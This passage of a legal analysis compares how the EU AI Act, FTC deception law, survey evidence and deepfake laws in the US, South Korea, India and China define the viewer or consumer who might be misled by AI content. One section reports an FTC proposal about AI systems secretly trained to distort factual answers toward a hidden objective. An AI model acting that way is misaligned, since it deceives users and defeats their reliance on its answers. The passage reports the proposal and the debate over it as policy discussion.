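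A company can also comply with one law and break the other. *Update on AI transparency in advertising* (2026), an analysis by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, gives the example of a celebrity testimonial that is correctly labelled as AI but creates the impression that the celebrity endorses the product. The advertisement satisfies the labelling rule but may still be unfair. Conversely, an unlabelled AI-generated video of a toy doing only what it can really do might break the labelling rule without misleading the average consumer about anything that affects a purchase.

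The Commission's advertising examples make the separation less clear. An AI-generated product image is a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it look better than it is. A real car in front of an AI-generated background is not a deepfake if the advertisement is not likely to mislead people about the car. In both cases the Commission considers what viewers would believe about the product, as a court would under consumer law.

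Neither example covers an AI-generated video that represents a product accurately, such as one of a toy robot dog climbing stairs that the real toy can climb. This video seems to be a deepfake under the Act's definition, which covers content that falsely appears authentic *or* truthful, because a viewer could wrongly think that somebody filmed the toy. The examples could support the opposite reading, since the video misleads nobody about the toy, but they come from non-binding guidelines, while the definition is in the Act itself.

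### Evidently artistic or satirical work

How prominently a deployer must disclose some deepfakes also depends on the audience. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or similar work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor would still need some disclosure, but not necessarily a label across the actor's face.

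Applying the word "evidently" also requires a judgement about perception. According to the European Commission, the nature of the work should be evident to the people exposed to it, and content that may seem ambiguous to the audience does not qualify for the exception. Relevant signs include exaggeration, a setting that people associate with satire or fiction, and the audience's expectations. The Commission does not say whether a satirical video qualifies if most viewers get the joke but some older viewers take it for news. Its strict reading of the exception suggests that the video would need an ordinary label. A satirist might reasonably object that jokes everyone is certain to recognise are often weak, and that a prominent label can ruin a good one.

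Advertisers will seldom benefit from the lighter rule. The Commission accepts that an advertisement may occasionally be evidently creative or fictional, but it excludes a teleshopping-style video in which simulated consumers use a product to persuade viewers to buy it. Gleiss Lutz concludes that an avant-garde style would not qualify such a video for the lighter rule. The firm writes that the ordinary rule applies to works that both inform and entertain only if the informative part predominates. The Commission is stricter and says the informative character "should always prevail".

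### How different are the two tests in practice?

Formally, a chatbot provider considers an average person, while a publisher of deepfakes considers the whole foreseeable audience. But the European Commission also writes that a provider cannot rely on the obviousness exception if the public can use the system and the users include vulnerable people "for whom the interaction is less obvious". Ruling out the exception because of these users is much stricter than assuming a less perceptive average person.

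Suppose that 95 of every 100 visitors to a chat page recognise the AI, and the other five, mostly children, do not. The average visitor would recognise the AI, so the provider might not need a notice if only that visitor counted. But the presence of children rules out the exception to the notice requirement, and the provider has to inform everybody. The result is the same as if the Commission had asked whether the chatbot would fool part of the foreseeable audience.

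The exclusion can't apply to every product that a vulnerable person might use. The Commission lists AI built into home appliances as an example of obvious AI, even though elderly people use appliances such as washing machines. The Commission's examples are more consistent if the exception is unavailable only when vulnerable people are likely to be among the users and the AI is less obvious to them. The condition that AI in video games be obvious to all users also supports this reading.

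On this reading, the average person matters mainly for systems that only trained or specialised people can use. For systems open to the public, the chatbot test protects almost as widely as the deepfake test. The chatbot test may even be stricter in one respect, because a provider must show that almost no doubt remains, whereas content is a deepfake only if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A viewer's doubt about whether a voice is human could therefore be enough to require a chatbot notice, but might not be enough to make a recording a deepfake.

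The Court of Justice might not accept this reading. Article 50(1) refers to a reasonably observant person, and a provider could argue that the Commission has replaced that person with the least observant member of the public. The Commission could answer that, under recital 132 of the Act, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. But the guidelines also apply that recital to the design of the notice, so the provider could reply that vulnerable users affect how it must inform people rather than whether it must inform them.

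### Whether people understand the label

Once a deployer decides that content needs a label, it must decide who has to understand the label. The draft assessed deepfakes by their audience but required only that labels be understandable to "natural persons", so the Deutscher Anwaltverein asked which standard applied. In the July text, the European Commission says that the audience must easily understand the label, including children or people with disabilities if they are foreseeably part of that audience. If the target audience includes children, the label must also be child-friendly.

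Here the Commission assumes, more realistically, that people pay less attention than the word "observant" suggests. A label is not clear if people can easily miss it "under normal exposure or interaction conditions". For a short video, normal exposure surely includes somebody scrolling while cooking. A faint line that a careful viewer could find would probably fail this test, whatever a court decided about the average consumer. If viewers may join a video partway through, a label at the beginning is not enough, and the deployer should repeat it later where possible.

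### How many people, and what evidence?

The European Commission's guidelines say that fooling part of the audience may be enough to make content a deepfake, but they set no minimum percentage or number of people. If a million people see a video that would fool only a few hundred with poor eyesight, the guidelines don't settle whether it is a deepfake. The word "may" allows an authority to ignore such a small group or to decide that it is large enough. The duty to label certain AI-written texts similarly depends on whether they are accessible to a "fairly large number" of readers. The Deutscher Anwaltverein had asked whether that meant 500 or 5,000, but the July text gives no figure.

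A chatbot provider must also show that its chatbot is obviously an AI, but the Commission does not say whether this requires a survey, an experiment or just a written argument. Deployers assess a deepfake's resemblance case by case, and no method is required for that either. The Deutscher Anwaltverein suggested, in its comments on the separate duty to add machine-readable marks, that studies with test users could show whether people understand the marks. A provider could use the same method to find out whether people recognise its chatbot as an AI.

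In one of the Commission's examples of how the Act applies, researchers studying whether people can tell a speaking AI from a human don't have to reveal the AI, as long as the system serves only research. A shop could not use this exception to withhold the notice from ordinary customers by calling it an experiment. A study also might not settle the legal question. If it found that 4% of older participants mistook a chatbot for a person, the provider would still have to guess whether 4% amounted to "almost no doubt".

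The uncertainty can be expensive. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A cautious company will therefore usually disclose when in doubt, so the lack of a threshold probably favours viewers who are easily fooled.

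### The toy shop's chatbot and advertisement

Suppose the toy shop runs an AI chatbot called Anna on its public website, with a photograph of a smiling woman. The shop has put the system into service under its own name, so it is the provider. It can foresee that parents, grandparents and some children will use the chat. Anna writes fluently and looks human, so even an average parent might be unsure whether Anna is an AI, and some of the children would probably believe Anna is a person. The shop must therefore tell users at the start that Anna is an AI, in words that a child can understand, and calling Anna an "assistant" would not be enough.

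The shop might instead replace the photograph with a drawing of a robot and rename the chatbot Robot Buddy. Gleiss Lutz thinks a name like this could often be enough without the words "artificial intelligence", but adds that it is not yet clear whether this view will prevail. A young child might well think Robot Buddy is the name of a person at the shop, so a plain sentence saying that the chatbot is an AI would be safer. If the shop offered a separate chatbot only to the professional programmers who maintain its website, it could probably omit the notice.

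If the shop generated the robot-dog advertisement itself, it is the deployer. The video is very probably a deepfake, because it closely resembles a real toy in a plausible house, and the shop intends to show it to the public and can foresee that the audience will include older viewers and children who take the footage for real. The lighter rule for creative works is unlikely to apply, because the video mainly demonstrates a product to sell it. The shop therefore needs a clear label from the moment people first see the video.

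If the shop filmed the toy on a real staircase and used AI only to replace the wallpaper, the video would probably not need a label. If the shop also generated the staircase, whether the video needed a label would depend on whether the toy can climb a real staircase like it. A video of the toy dog flying to the moon would probably not need a label, even if some six-year-olds believed the toy could do that.

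## Who is the reasonable consumer in American law, and how many must be misled?

For much of the twentieth century, American law protected the very credulous consumer, whom the European standard mostly leaves out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) now considers how a practice would affect a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Commissioners and judges have been fairly willing to say whether a particular percentage of misled consumers is enough to make a practice deceptive, but they have never settled on one figure.

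### From the credulous to the reasonable

In 1937 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC against an encyclopaedia company. The company's salesmen had told families that the books were free and that they would pay only for an updating service. In fact, the price covered both. An appeals court had doubted that anybody would be foolish enough to believe the salesmen, but the Supreme Court replied that laws protect "the trusting as well as the suspicious".

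In 1944 a federal appeals court in New York went further and upheld an FTC order against the cosmetics company Charles of the Ritz over a face cream called "Rejuvenescence". The company argued that no straight-thinking person would expect the cream to restore lost youth, but the court said the law protected the whole public, including "the ignorant, the unthinking and the credulous". In the same year, the court let the FTC stop a company from calling its hair dye permanent because the dye had no effect on hair that had yet to grow, even though the judges could scarcely imagine a customer who thought it did.

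This rule made some sense for an agency that tries to prevent harm. Swindlers often need only a few people to believe them, and a standard based on sensible people would leave those few unprotected. But almost any statement will mislead somebody, so the FTC could have used the rule against honest sellers too.

The commissioners acknowledged this problem in *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963). Kirchner advertised a swimming aid, worn under a bathing suit, as "invisible". This was false, but the commissioners did not expect buyers to take it literally. In a passage the FTC later quoted as policy, they wrote that "a few misguided souls" may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that a baker can still sell American-made pastry under that name. An advertiser is not liable merely because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience unreasonably misunderstands a claim.

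That sentence combines a judgement about how many people are misled with one about who they are and what mistake they make. Suppose 3% of viewers believe the toy shop's robot dog can climb stairs because the AI-generated video shows it doing so. They are few, but their belief is hardly outlandish and they may otherwise be typical buyers, so the shop has no clear excuse under *Kirchner*.

The older rule also survived *Kirchner* for a while. *Consumer Miscomprehension as a Challenge to FTC Prosecutions of Deceptive Advertising* (Preston and Richards, 1986) quotes a 1964 FTC decision about watches with misleading price tickets. The FTC insisted on protecting a minority of buyers "even though they may be more susceptible" than the majority.

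### The 1983 policy statement

The FTC set out its present approach in its Policy Statement on Deception, a 1983 letter to a congressional committee. Two commissioners dissented. Under the statement, the FTC must find a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.

Under the first element, the FTC determines what the advertisement communicates. If the toy shop prints "climbs stairs" on the box, the words themselves establish the claim. If the shop only shows the dog on a staircase, the claim is implied, and the FTC will often infer it from the advertisement as a whole. When the advertisement alone does not make the meaning clear, the FTC requires outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony or a survey.

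The second element is how people interpret the claim. An interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers do not share it. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The shop therefore could not defend itself merely by proving that most viewers took the staircase scene as a joke.

The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. "The world's most lovable dog" would probably qualify. But when a company called a television antenna an "electronic miracle", the commissioners rejected its puffery defence. They thought the phrase, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, would encourage people to believe that the antenna was superior.

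The FTC presumes that express claims are material, meaning that they matter to buyers, and it usually presumes the same of claims about safety, cost or performance. In other cases it may need evidence, such as buyers paying more for a product with the advertised feature. It does not ask whether buyers' preferences are sensible. With AI-generated advertising, for example, some people may prefer a toy that real families appear to have filmed in use. If that preference affects what they buy, a false impression of authenticity is material, even if genuine footage would have shown the same thing.

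### Children, the terminally ill and doctors

If a seller targets a specific audience, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that audience. The policy statement gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples. When a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers "the ordinary member of that group", who may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated promises. When a company advertises a prescription drug to doctors, the FTC takes their knowledge into account. The standard can therefore be more or less protective depending on the audience.

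Young children tend to take claims literally, as Starek (1997), then an FTC commissioner, explained in a speech. A child who sees a toy ballerina twirling alone may reasonably believe that she can dance by herself. A child may also believe that a toy helicopter comes fully assembled, so the FTC requires a disclosure if it needs significant assembly. Starek described one settlement that closely resembles the robot-dog example. Toy vehicles in television advertisements appeared to drive and fly under their own power, but people off-screen were moving them with wires and other hidden devices. The manufacturer had to offer refunds. A shop that generated a video of its toy climbing stairs would create the same kind of false belief if the real toy could not climb them.

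It can be hard to say when an advertisement targets children. One FTC rule on pay-per-call telephone services treated an advertisement as directed to an age group if reliable evidence showed that the group made up more than 50% of the audience. Without such evidence, the FTC considered the advertisement's subject and tone and the programme in which it appeared. Under a similar rule, a robot-dog video shown between cartoons would probably count as directed to children, but the same video shown to everyone would not.

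The 1983 statement is inconsistent about groups that a seller affects but does not target. In its summary, the FTC says it will judge a practice from a group's perspective if the practice "affects or is directed primarily to" that group. In the fuller discussion, it mentions only targeting. The wider wording could help older viewers who mistake the robot-dog video for real footage. Under the narrower wording, they would count only as part of the general audience. The EU's directive covers untargeted groups more explicitly, but only if the practice is likely to distort the behaviour of that group alone, a condition the FTC does not set.

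### A significant minority of whom?

For the general audience, footnote 20 of the 1983 statement sets the threshold at "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". According to Preston and Richards, the commissioners who adopted this wording meant it to replace an earlier standard for how many people had to be misled. The footnote contains no percentage, and it is not obvious how to calculate one.

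A researcher can find out that a fifth of respondents believe the robot dog climbs stairs, but can't easily tell which respondents are reasonable. A practical approach is to measure the share of all relevant consumers who hold the false belief, then ask whether it was reasonable to form it. The two questions are connected, because a belief that a quarter of buyers share is hard to dismiss as outlandish. Still, a judge could decide that many people had been careless, or that a small group had made an understandable mistake.

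### How a survey counts the misled

Surveys are particularly important when a company sues a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. A court can usually act against a literally false claim without evidence of what consumers thought, but if the claim is literally true or ambiguous, the company suing normally has to show that it misleads a substantial part of its audience. Shari Diamond's *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, which the Federal Judicial Center publishes for judges, explains how to design and assess surveys for this purpose.

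Suppose a rival toymaker sues the shop because the robot-dog video implies that the toy can climb stairs, which it can't. The rival hires a survey expert, who first defines the population, meaning the people whose beliefs matter to the case. Here, that might be adults who expect to buy an electronic toy in the next year. Surveying only robotics hobbyists would probably understate how many buyers the video misleads, while surveying the whole country would include many people who will never consider buying the toy. Grandparents who buy toys should be in the population even if the shop was thinking mainly of parents.

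The expert then takes a sample that resembles the population and randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. An online panel is convenient, but it may miss people who rarely use the internet and who might find AI-generated video especially hard to recognise. A language model could answer the survey even more cheaply, but the expert would first have to show that its answers matched those of real buyers.

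One group watches the actual advertisement, and the other watches a control version, which should be the same except for the feature the rival objects to. In this case, the control could show the dog trotting across a flat floor and coming back with the slipper. Some people who see the control will still say the toy can climb stairs. They may assume that all robot dogs can, or they may be guessing. The staircase scene can't have caused those answers, because these people never saw it.

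Both groups answer the same questions. The interviewer might begin with "What, if anything, did the video tell you about what the toy can do?" A later question can mention stairs if it gives equal prominence to the possible answers, including that the video suggested nothing either way. "Did the video make you think the toy could climb stairs?" would be a leading question because it reveals which belief the expert is looking for. Respondents should also be free to say they don't know.

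Even apparently harmless wording in a survey question can change the result. Preston and Richards describe a survey about a sweater labelled "Cashmora", with "No cashmere" in smaller print. When interviewers asked people what they thought of the sweater, 12% volunteered that it contained cashmere. The figure was 15% when interviewers asked whether people would be interested in buying it, and 22% when they asked what it was made of. The last question drew attention to the material, but a shopper might ask the same thing before buying.

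The last step is to subtract the control group's rate from the test group's. Suppose that 27% of the test group say that the robot dog can climb stairs, compared with 9% of the control group. The net deception rate is 27% − 9% = 18%. If there were 300 people in each group, 81 gave the wrong answer after seeing the advertisement and 27 after seeing the control. The expert therefore estimates that the staircase scene misled 54 people in the test group, although the survey can't identify which ones.

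The estimate is also uncertain. With 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the net rate runs from about 12% to 24%, and with 100 in each group, from about 8% to 28%. A court that thought 15% was enough might accept a result of 18%, but neither survey would rule out a true rate below 15%.

If 9% of viewers would have believed anyway that the toy climbs stairs, the scene could create that belief only in the remaining 91%. It did so in 18 of those 91, or about 20%. Lawyers normally report the simple difference of 18 percentage points instead, which describes the effect on the whole audience.

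The net rate depends heavily on the control. If the control video had a staircase in the background, perhaps 20% of its viewers would assume that the toy could climb it. The net rate would then fall from 18% to 7%, and the shop would look much less culpable. If the expert replaced the control video with a plain photograph of the toy, few people might mention stairs, but the difference between the groups would also reflect the music, the house and everything else missing from the photograph.

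The control must also suit the false belief the expert is testing. If the expert wants to know whether viewers wrongly think a camera filmed the dog, the AI-generated video of a flat floor won't work as a control. Viewers who thought a camera filmed that version would also be wrong, so subtracting their answers would hide most of the deception. A better control would be the staircase video with an AI label that nobody could miss. The share of people who still said a camera had filmed it would measure the error that remained despite the label.

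### Should everybody get a thirty per cent discount?

Around 1980, the advertising industry promoted a cruder form of subtraction. The American Association of Advertising Agencies suspected that regulators were treating ordinary misunderstandings as deception, and its educational foundation paid Jacob Jacoby and colleagues to study how often people misunderstand television. Preston and Richards explain that the researchers had 2,700 people in twelve shopping malls each watch two thirty-second clips from a set of 60 advertisements and programme excerpts. Each person then marked six statements about each clip as true or false, and about 30% of the answers were wrong.

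Preston and Richards infer from the project that its sponsors wanted the FTC to disregard this natural error rate. Under that approach, if 40% of viewers misunderstood an advertisement, only ten percentage points would count as deception. An advertisement that misled 15% would not count as deceptive at all.

The sponsors were right that a wrong answer in a survey does not prove that the advertisement caused it. But the 30% figure is a poor basis for discounting survey results in general. It averages many different messages and depends on the statements the researchers wrote. Anyone who had missed the relevant part of a clip and guessed would have been wrong about half the time. A control group accounts for the same problem much more precisely, because it measures error on the same question about a nearly identical advertisement.

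### What percentages have tribunals accepted?

The best-known figures come from an FTC case against Firestone, which had advertised its tyres as "safe under all conditions of use" and "free of all defects". Firestone produced a survey in which 85% of respondents did not understand the advertising to make the disputed claims. The appeals court still found it hard to overrule the FTC "if the ad thus misled 15% (or 10%) of the buying public". In the same case, the FTC rejected another allegation because only 1.4% of respondents had perceived the alleged meaning.

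Results under the Lanham Act are in a similar range. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered 7.5% too few in a dispute between antacid makers. In 2002 it accepted 15% in another antacid case, about whether the name "Mylanta Night Time Strength" wrongly suggested that the product was specially made for nighttime heartburn. The table adds older FTC figures from Preston and Richards.

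| Case | Share with the disputed belief | Was it enough? |
|---|---:|---|
| Hi-C fruit drink | 1 person in 13,000 | No |
| Firestone, a rejected allegation | 1.4% | No |
| Johnson & Johnson-Merck v. Rhône-Poulenc Rorer (1994) | 7.5% | No |
| Rhodes Pharmacal (1952) | 9% | Yes |
| Benrus Watch (1964) | 14% | Yes |
| Firestone, the claims about safety and defects | 15% | Yes |
| Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck (2002) | 15% | Yes |

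The figures do not measure the same thing, so we can't infer from them that the threshold is somewhere between 7.5% and 9%. The 15% in *Firestone* is everyone outside the 85%, with no subtraction for a control group. The *Benrus* survey asked what people believed about watch prices in general. In *Rhodes Pharmacal*, which concerned a supposed treatment for arthritis, the FTC thought a better survey would have found more misled consumers.

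Preston and Richards show why an even lower figure, 5%, sometimes cited from a case about buying on credit, is misleading. The survey respondents never saw the advertisement and were asked only whether they would expect to pay more on credit than in cash. Five per cent said no. The FTC reasoned that the advertisement would deceive those people and could deceive many others, so it never decided that 5% was enough. The percentages were much higher in several later cases, including 62% to 65% in one against Sun Oil.

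Neither the FTC Act nor the Lanham Act sets the number of consumers who must be misled, and there are good reasons not to add one. It is reasonable to tolerate fewer misled people when the consequences are worse, so a single number would not suit both a claim about a tyre's safety, where a mistake can kill somebody, and a claim about a sweater's fibre, where it usually costs some money. In *Firestone*, the commissioners wrote that they required "scrupulous accuracy" about safety.

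A fixed percentage would also leave lawyers arguing about which population to survey. Suppose that grandparents make up a tenth of the robot dog's potential buyers, and that the video misleads 80% of them but only 3% of the rest. The overall rate is 10.7%, which would be borderline in the cases above. If the relevant audience is grandparents, the rate is 80%, which would be far from borderline.

A published threshold would still have one advantage, because a company could test its advertisement in advance and know roughly whether it would pass. But the company would also need to know which survey population, questions and control a court would accept.

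### Is a reasonable person average or ideal?

The percentages measure how many people hold a belief, but not whether it was reasonable to form it. The FTC's vocabulary is ambiguous. The decisions it cites in the 1983 statement refer to the "average listener", the "typical buyer" and the "general populace", which sound like descriptions of real people. But the Danish pastry passage excludes some of them because their beliefs are foolish, which is a judgement about how people ought to think.

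In *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (2018), Kevin Tobia, a legal scholar and philosopher, investigated how people use the word "reasonable". In a series of experiments, he asked participants for the average, ideal or reasonable amount of something, such as the interest rate on a loan or the number of days to accept a contract offer. Their mean answers for the delay before a criminal trial were seventeen weeks for the average, seven for the ideal and ten for a reasonable delay. Across the legal examples, the amount people considered reasonable tended to fall between their estimate of the average and their ideal. Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of the two, and argues that the law should treat it as one.

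If the same is true of advertising, a reasonable viewer's level of care falls between how careful people usually are and how careful they ideally would be. Suppose people typically watch the robot-dog video for four seconds, while the ideal viewer would watch all thirty. A disclosure in the last five seconds would reach the ideal viewer but probably not the reasonable one. A disclosure in the sixth second would be harder to judge, because someone only slightly more patient than the typical viewer would see it.

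This is an extrapolation, since Tobia's participants judged quantities such as delays and interest rates, not whether somebody should have realized that an advertisement was misleading. The experiments also concern how ordinary people use the word "reasonable", and that usage matters when a jury applies the word but doesn't bind a judge or the FTC. Several American deepfake laws also refer to a "reasonable person", and courts applying them may face the same question.

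### What do people reasonably expect of an AI system?

In July 2026, the FTC proposed applying the reasonable-consumer test to the answers that AI systems give. The proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), concerns companies that market such systems. President Donald Trump had ordered the agency to issue a policy statement on state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal for comment (FTC, 2026).

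The FTC argues that AI companies have told users, directly and by implication, that they design their systems to give the best answers that technology and resources allow. Users therefore reasonably expect the system to pursue their objectives, not a hidden one. The FTC's example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices".

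Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the proposal does not treat hallucinations, meaning false outputs that result from technical limitations, as deceptive unless the company misrepresents how common they are. In a passage quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, the FTC also accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance. A company could pursue an objective users do not expect if it disclosed this prominently and persistently enough to change their expectations.

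The evidence for these expectations is thin. Sayyed (2026) points out in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the FTC relies largely on marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, including slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC also cites an article reporting that, more than 90% of the time, users accept AI outputs without checking them. Its main evidence that companies may be secretly distorting facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

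Sayyed regards many of the slogans as puffery. He argues that if the FTC thinks they imply something more specific, the 1983 statement requires it to produce evidence, such as surveys, for each company. The figure on checking shows that people rely on AI, but not what they believe its developers trained it to do. Someone who asks for a pancake recipe may not check it because a bad pancake doesn't matter much.

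Another objection is that AI companies already warn users about mistakes. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) quotes such warnings from several companies, including OpenAI's statement that accuracy "will never reach 100%". It concludes that there is little basis for thinking that a reasonable consumer expects perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. This is a good answer to the claim that AI companies promise perfection, but a weaker one to the FTC, which is concerned with what a system aims to do. A user who knows that a chatbot makes mistakes may still assume that nobody designed it to make them. Some of the warnings appear in terms of service, and the 1983 statement recognises that fine print may not correct a misleading impression.

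Sayyed raises a harder objection about consistency. A system that refuses a request for an undisclosed safety reason also departs from what the user asked for. The FTC exempts some of these refusals, including limits imposed for cybersecurity, but it does not show that users expect these limits and would be surprised by the others. There is also not always one best answer to depart from, since two good advisers could respond quite differently to a question about a troubled marriage.

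Some consumer advocates describe almost the opposite expectation. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* quotes an advocate who says people expect companies to test AI systems rigorously and rid them of bias and discrimination. A user with that expectation might welcome some of the adjustments the FTC considers suspect. Both descriptions probably fit some users, so it would be useful to know how many hold each view and whether it affects which system they choose.

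A survey could investigate this, but the usual control would work less well than for the robot dog. A researcher could show one group a page with a company's slogans and another group the same page without them, then ask both what the system is designed to do. People who already use chatbots would bring their own expectations, so the two groups might give much the same answers. The net rate would then be close to zero even if nearly everyone expected undistorted answers. This would be evidence that the slogans had not created the expectation, but not that users lacked it. The FTC might still argue that the company had misled users by omission, a claim for which the 1983 statement sometimes requires evidence of what consumers expect.

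Other critics dispute the FTC's authority to act at all. ICLE argues that the First Amendment protects developers' editorial choices and that the FTC should not decide whether individual chatbot answers are true. Sayyed and ICLE doubt the FTC's suggestion that federal law overrides state AI laws that conflict with the agency's theory. The Consumer Federation of America's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) calls for the FTC to withdraw the whole statement, as does the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026).

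The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and at the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal. Even a final version would not be a binding rule. To win a case, the FTC would still have to show that a particular company had misled reasonable users about something material.

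## Which viewer do deepfake laws outside the EU assume?

American deepfake laws mostly judge content by how it would appear to a reasonable person, a standard like the FTC's reasonable consumer but not limited to buyers. South Korea, India and China regulate content that looks real or could confuse people, and their rules leave the viewer largely undefined.

### The wording of the laws

The US Congress passed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) to stop people publishing intimate images of others without consent. A computer-made image counts as a "digital forgery" if, "when viewed as a whole by a reasonable person", it is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". Because the reasonable person considers the whole image, a flaw that only an expert would notice, such as a misshapen earring, probably wouldn't stop it from counting as a forgery.

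It is less clear whether a caption reading "AI-generated" is part of the whole. If it is, someone could publish a realistic forgery and escape the Act by labelling it. That would defeat much of the Act's purpose, because such an image can humiliate a person even if nobody believes it. A court would therefore have good reason to consider the image without its caption.

The Act's separate treatment of minors covers those depicted, not those viewing. A victim who wants a platform to remove an image does not have to show that anyone would take it for real. The request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the victim believes in good faith that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image.

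Minnesota, California and Hawaii have each passed a law against deepfakes in elections that refers to a reasonable person or viewer. Under Minnesota's law, a deepfake must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts" something that the individual did not say or do, according to the text quoted by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents two people challenging the law. California's AB 2839 covers altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Hawaii's Act 191 refers to "a reasonable viewer or listener", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

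Under Hawaii's law, organisations that represent "voters likely to be deceived" can also sue. But content counts as deceptive only if it would mislead a reasonable viewer, and those voters may be easier to fool. An organisation for older voters could perhaps sue on their behalf and lose because a reasonable viewer would have recognised the fake.

Minnesota has a separate ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people. Its test includes whether a "person would believe that the intimate part belongs to the identifiable individual", according to a court filing by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). A viewer could notice that the background is artificial and still believe this. The ban was due to take effect on 1 August 2026. A federal judge has refused more than once to block it at the AI company xAI's request, according to the office's *Judge again denies X.AI's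 attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 31(3) covers AI outputs that are "difficult to distinguish from reality", in the law firm Shin & Kim's translation, but does not specify for whom this must be difficult. Companies that offer AI services must label such outputs so that users can clearly recognise that AI made them. The duty does not apply to people who use AI as a tool, according to The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled*. Under a draft of the Act's implementing decree, companies also had to consider users' age and physical condition, according to the same newspaper's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*. This seems to affect how a company informs people, not whether an output is hard to distinguish from reality.

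India's amended IT Rules took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *India's New Deepfake Regulation*. They cover audio and visual content that appears "real, authentic or true" and portrays a person or event in a way that "is, or is likely to be perceived as indistinguishable from" a real one, as quoted in Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*. The rules do not specify whose perception counts. Their definition of covered content excludes routine or good-faith activities such as editing, translation and accessibility improvements, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content*.

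China's rules refer to the public instead of an individual viewer. Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires conspicuous labels on the output of certain services that "might cause confusion or mislead the public". The services include chatbots, voice imitation, face swapping and realistic virtual scenes. In March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued more detailed labelling measures, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), based partly on these provisions.

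| Law | Who is the viewer? | What must the viewer be unable to tell? | Do vulnerable groups change the test? | What evidence is required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole | Whether the image is an authentic depiction of the person | No | No viewer evidence named; a removal request needs only a statement about consent |
| Minnesota election law | A reasonable person | Whether the individual really said or did it | Not in the definition | None named in the definition |
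| California AB 2839 | A reasonable person | Whether the media is an authentic record | Not in the definition | Clear and convincing evidence of a violation, but not that anyone was misled |
| Hawaii Act 191 | A reasonable viewer or listener | Whether the individual really said or did it | Not in the definition, but groups for voters likely to be deceived can sue | None named in the definition |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Unnamed | Whether the output is real | Under the draft decree, apparently only for the label | None named in Article 31(3) |
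| India's IT Rules | Unnamed | Whether the person or event is real | Not in the definition | None named in the definition |
| China's deep synthesis provisions | The public | Not specified; possible confusion is enough | No | None named |

As worded, these laws do not require a prosecutor, judge or company to ask any viewer what they believed. They also do not call for the kind of survey used in American advertising disputes.

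### One image under three tests

The laws use three different tests for deception. The first is whether content is indistinguishable from real, meaning that a viewer can't tell it from a genuine recording. The second is whether it is likely to be taken as real, which also depends on what viewers know and where they see it. The third, whether it might confuse the public, is broader because it arguably includes content that only leaves people unsure, and because the public includes many people who know less than a reasonable person does.

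Dawn O'Brien, who challenged Hawaii's law, wanted to post an AI-generated image of President Trump endorsing Josh Green, the state's Democratic governor. If the image had no visible flaws, it would be indistinguishable from a photograph. But a reasonable voter who knows the two belong to opposing parties would probably not believe the endorsement, so the image might not count as deceptive under a test based on belief. It might still confuse the public, since some people who don't follow politics would believe it and others would wonder whether it was real.

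The opposite can happen with a crude image. Suppose the toy shop's AI-generated picture shows its robot dog with five legs. Anyone who counts the legs can tell that the picture isn't an ordinary photograph, so it is not indistinguishable from one. But someone scrolling quickly might not count them and could easily take the picture for real. India's definition may cover both kinds of image, because content qualifies if it *is* indistinguishable from reality or if people are likely to *perceive* it that way.

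China's test is harder to apply to a single image because Article 17 describes services that might mislead the public. A face-swapping app might therefore have to label all its output, even a picture of somebody's grandfather as an astronaut that his family would know was fake.

### A parody that some people share as fact

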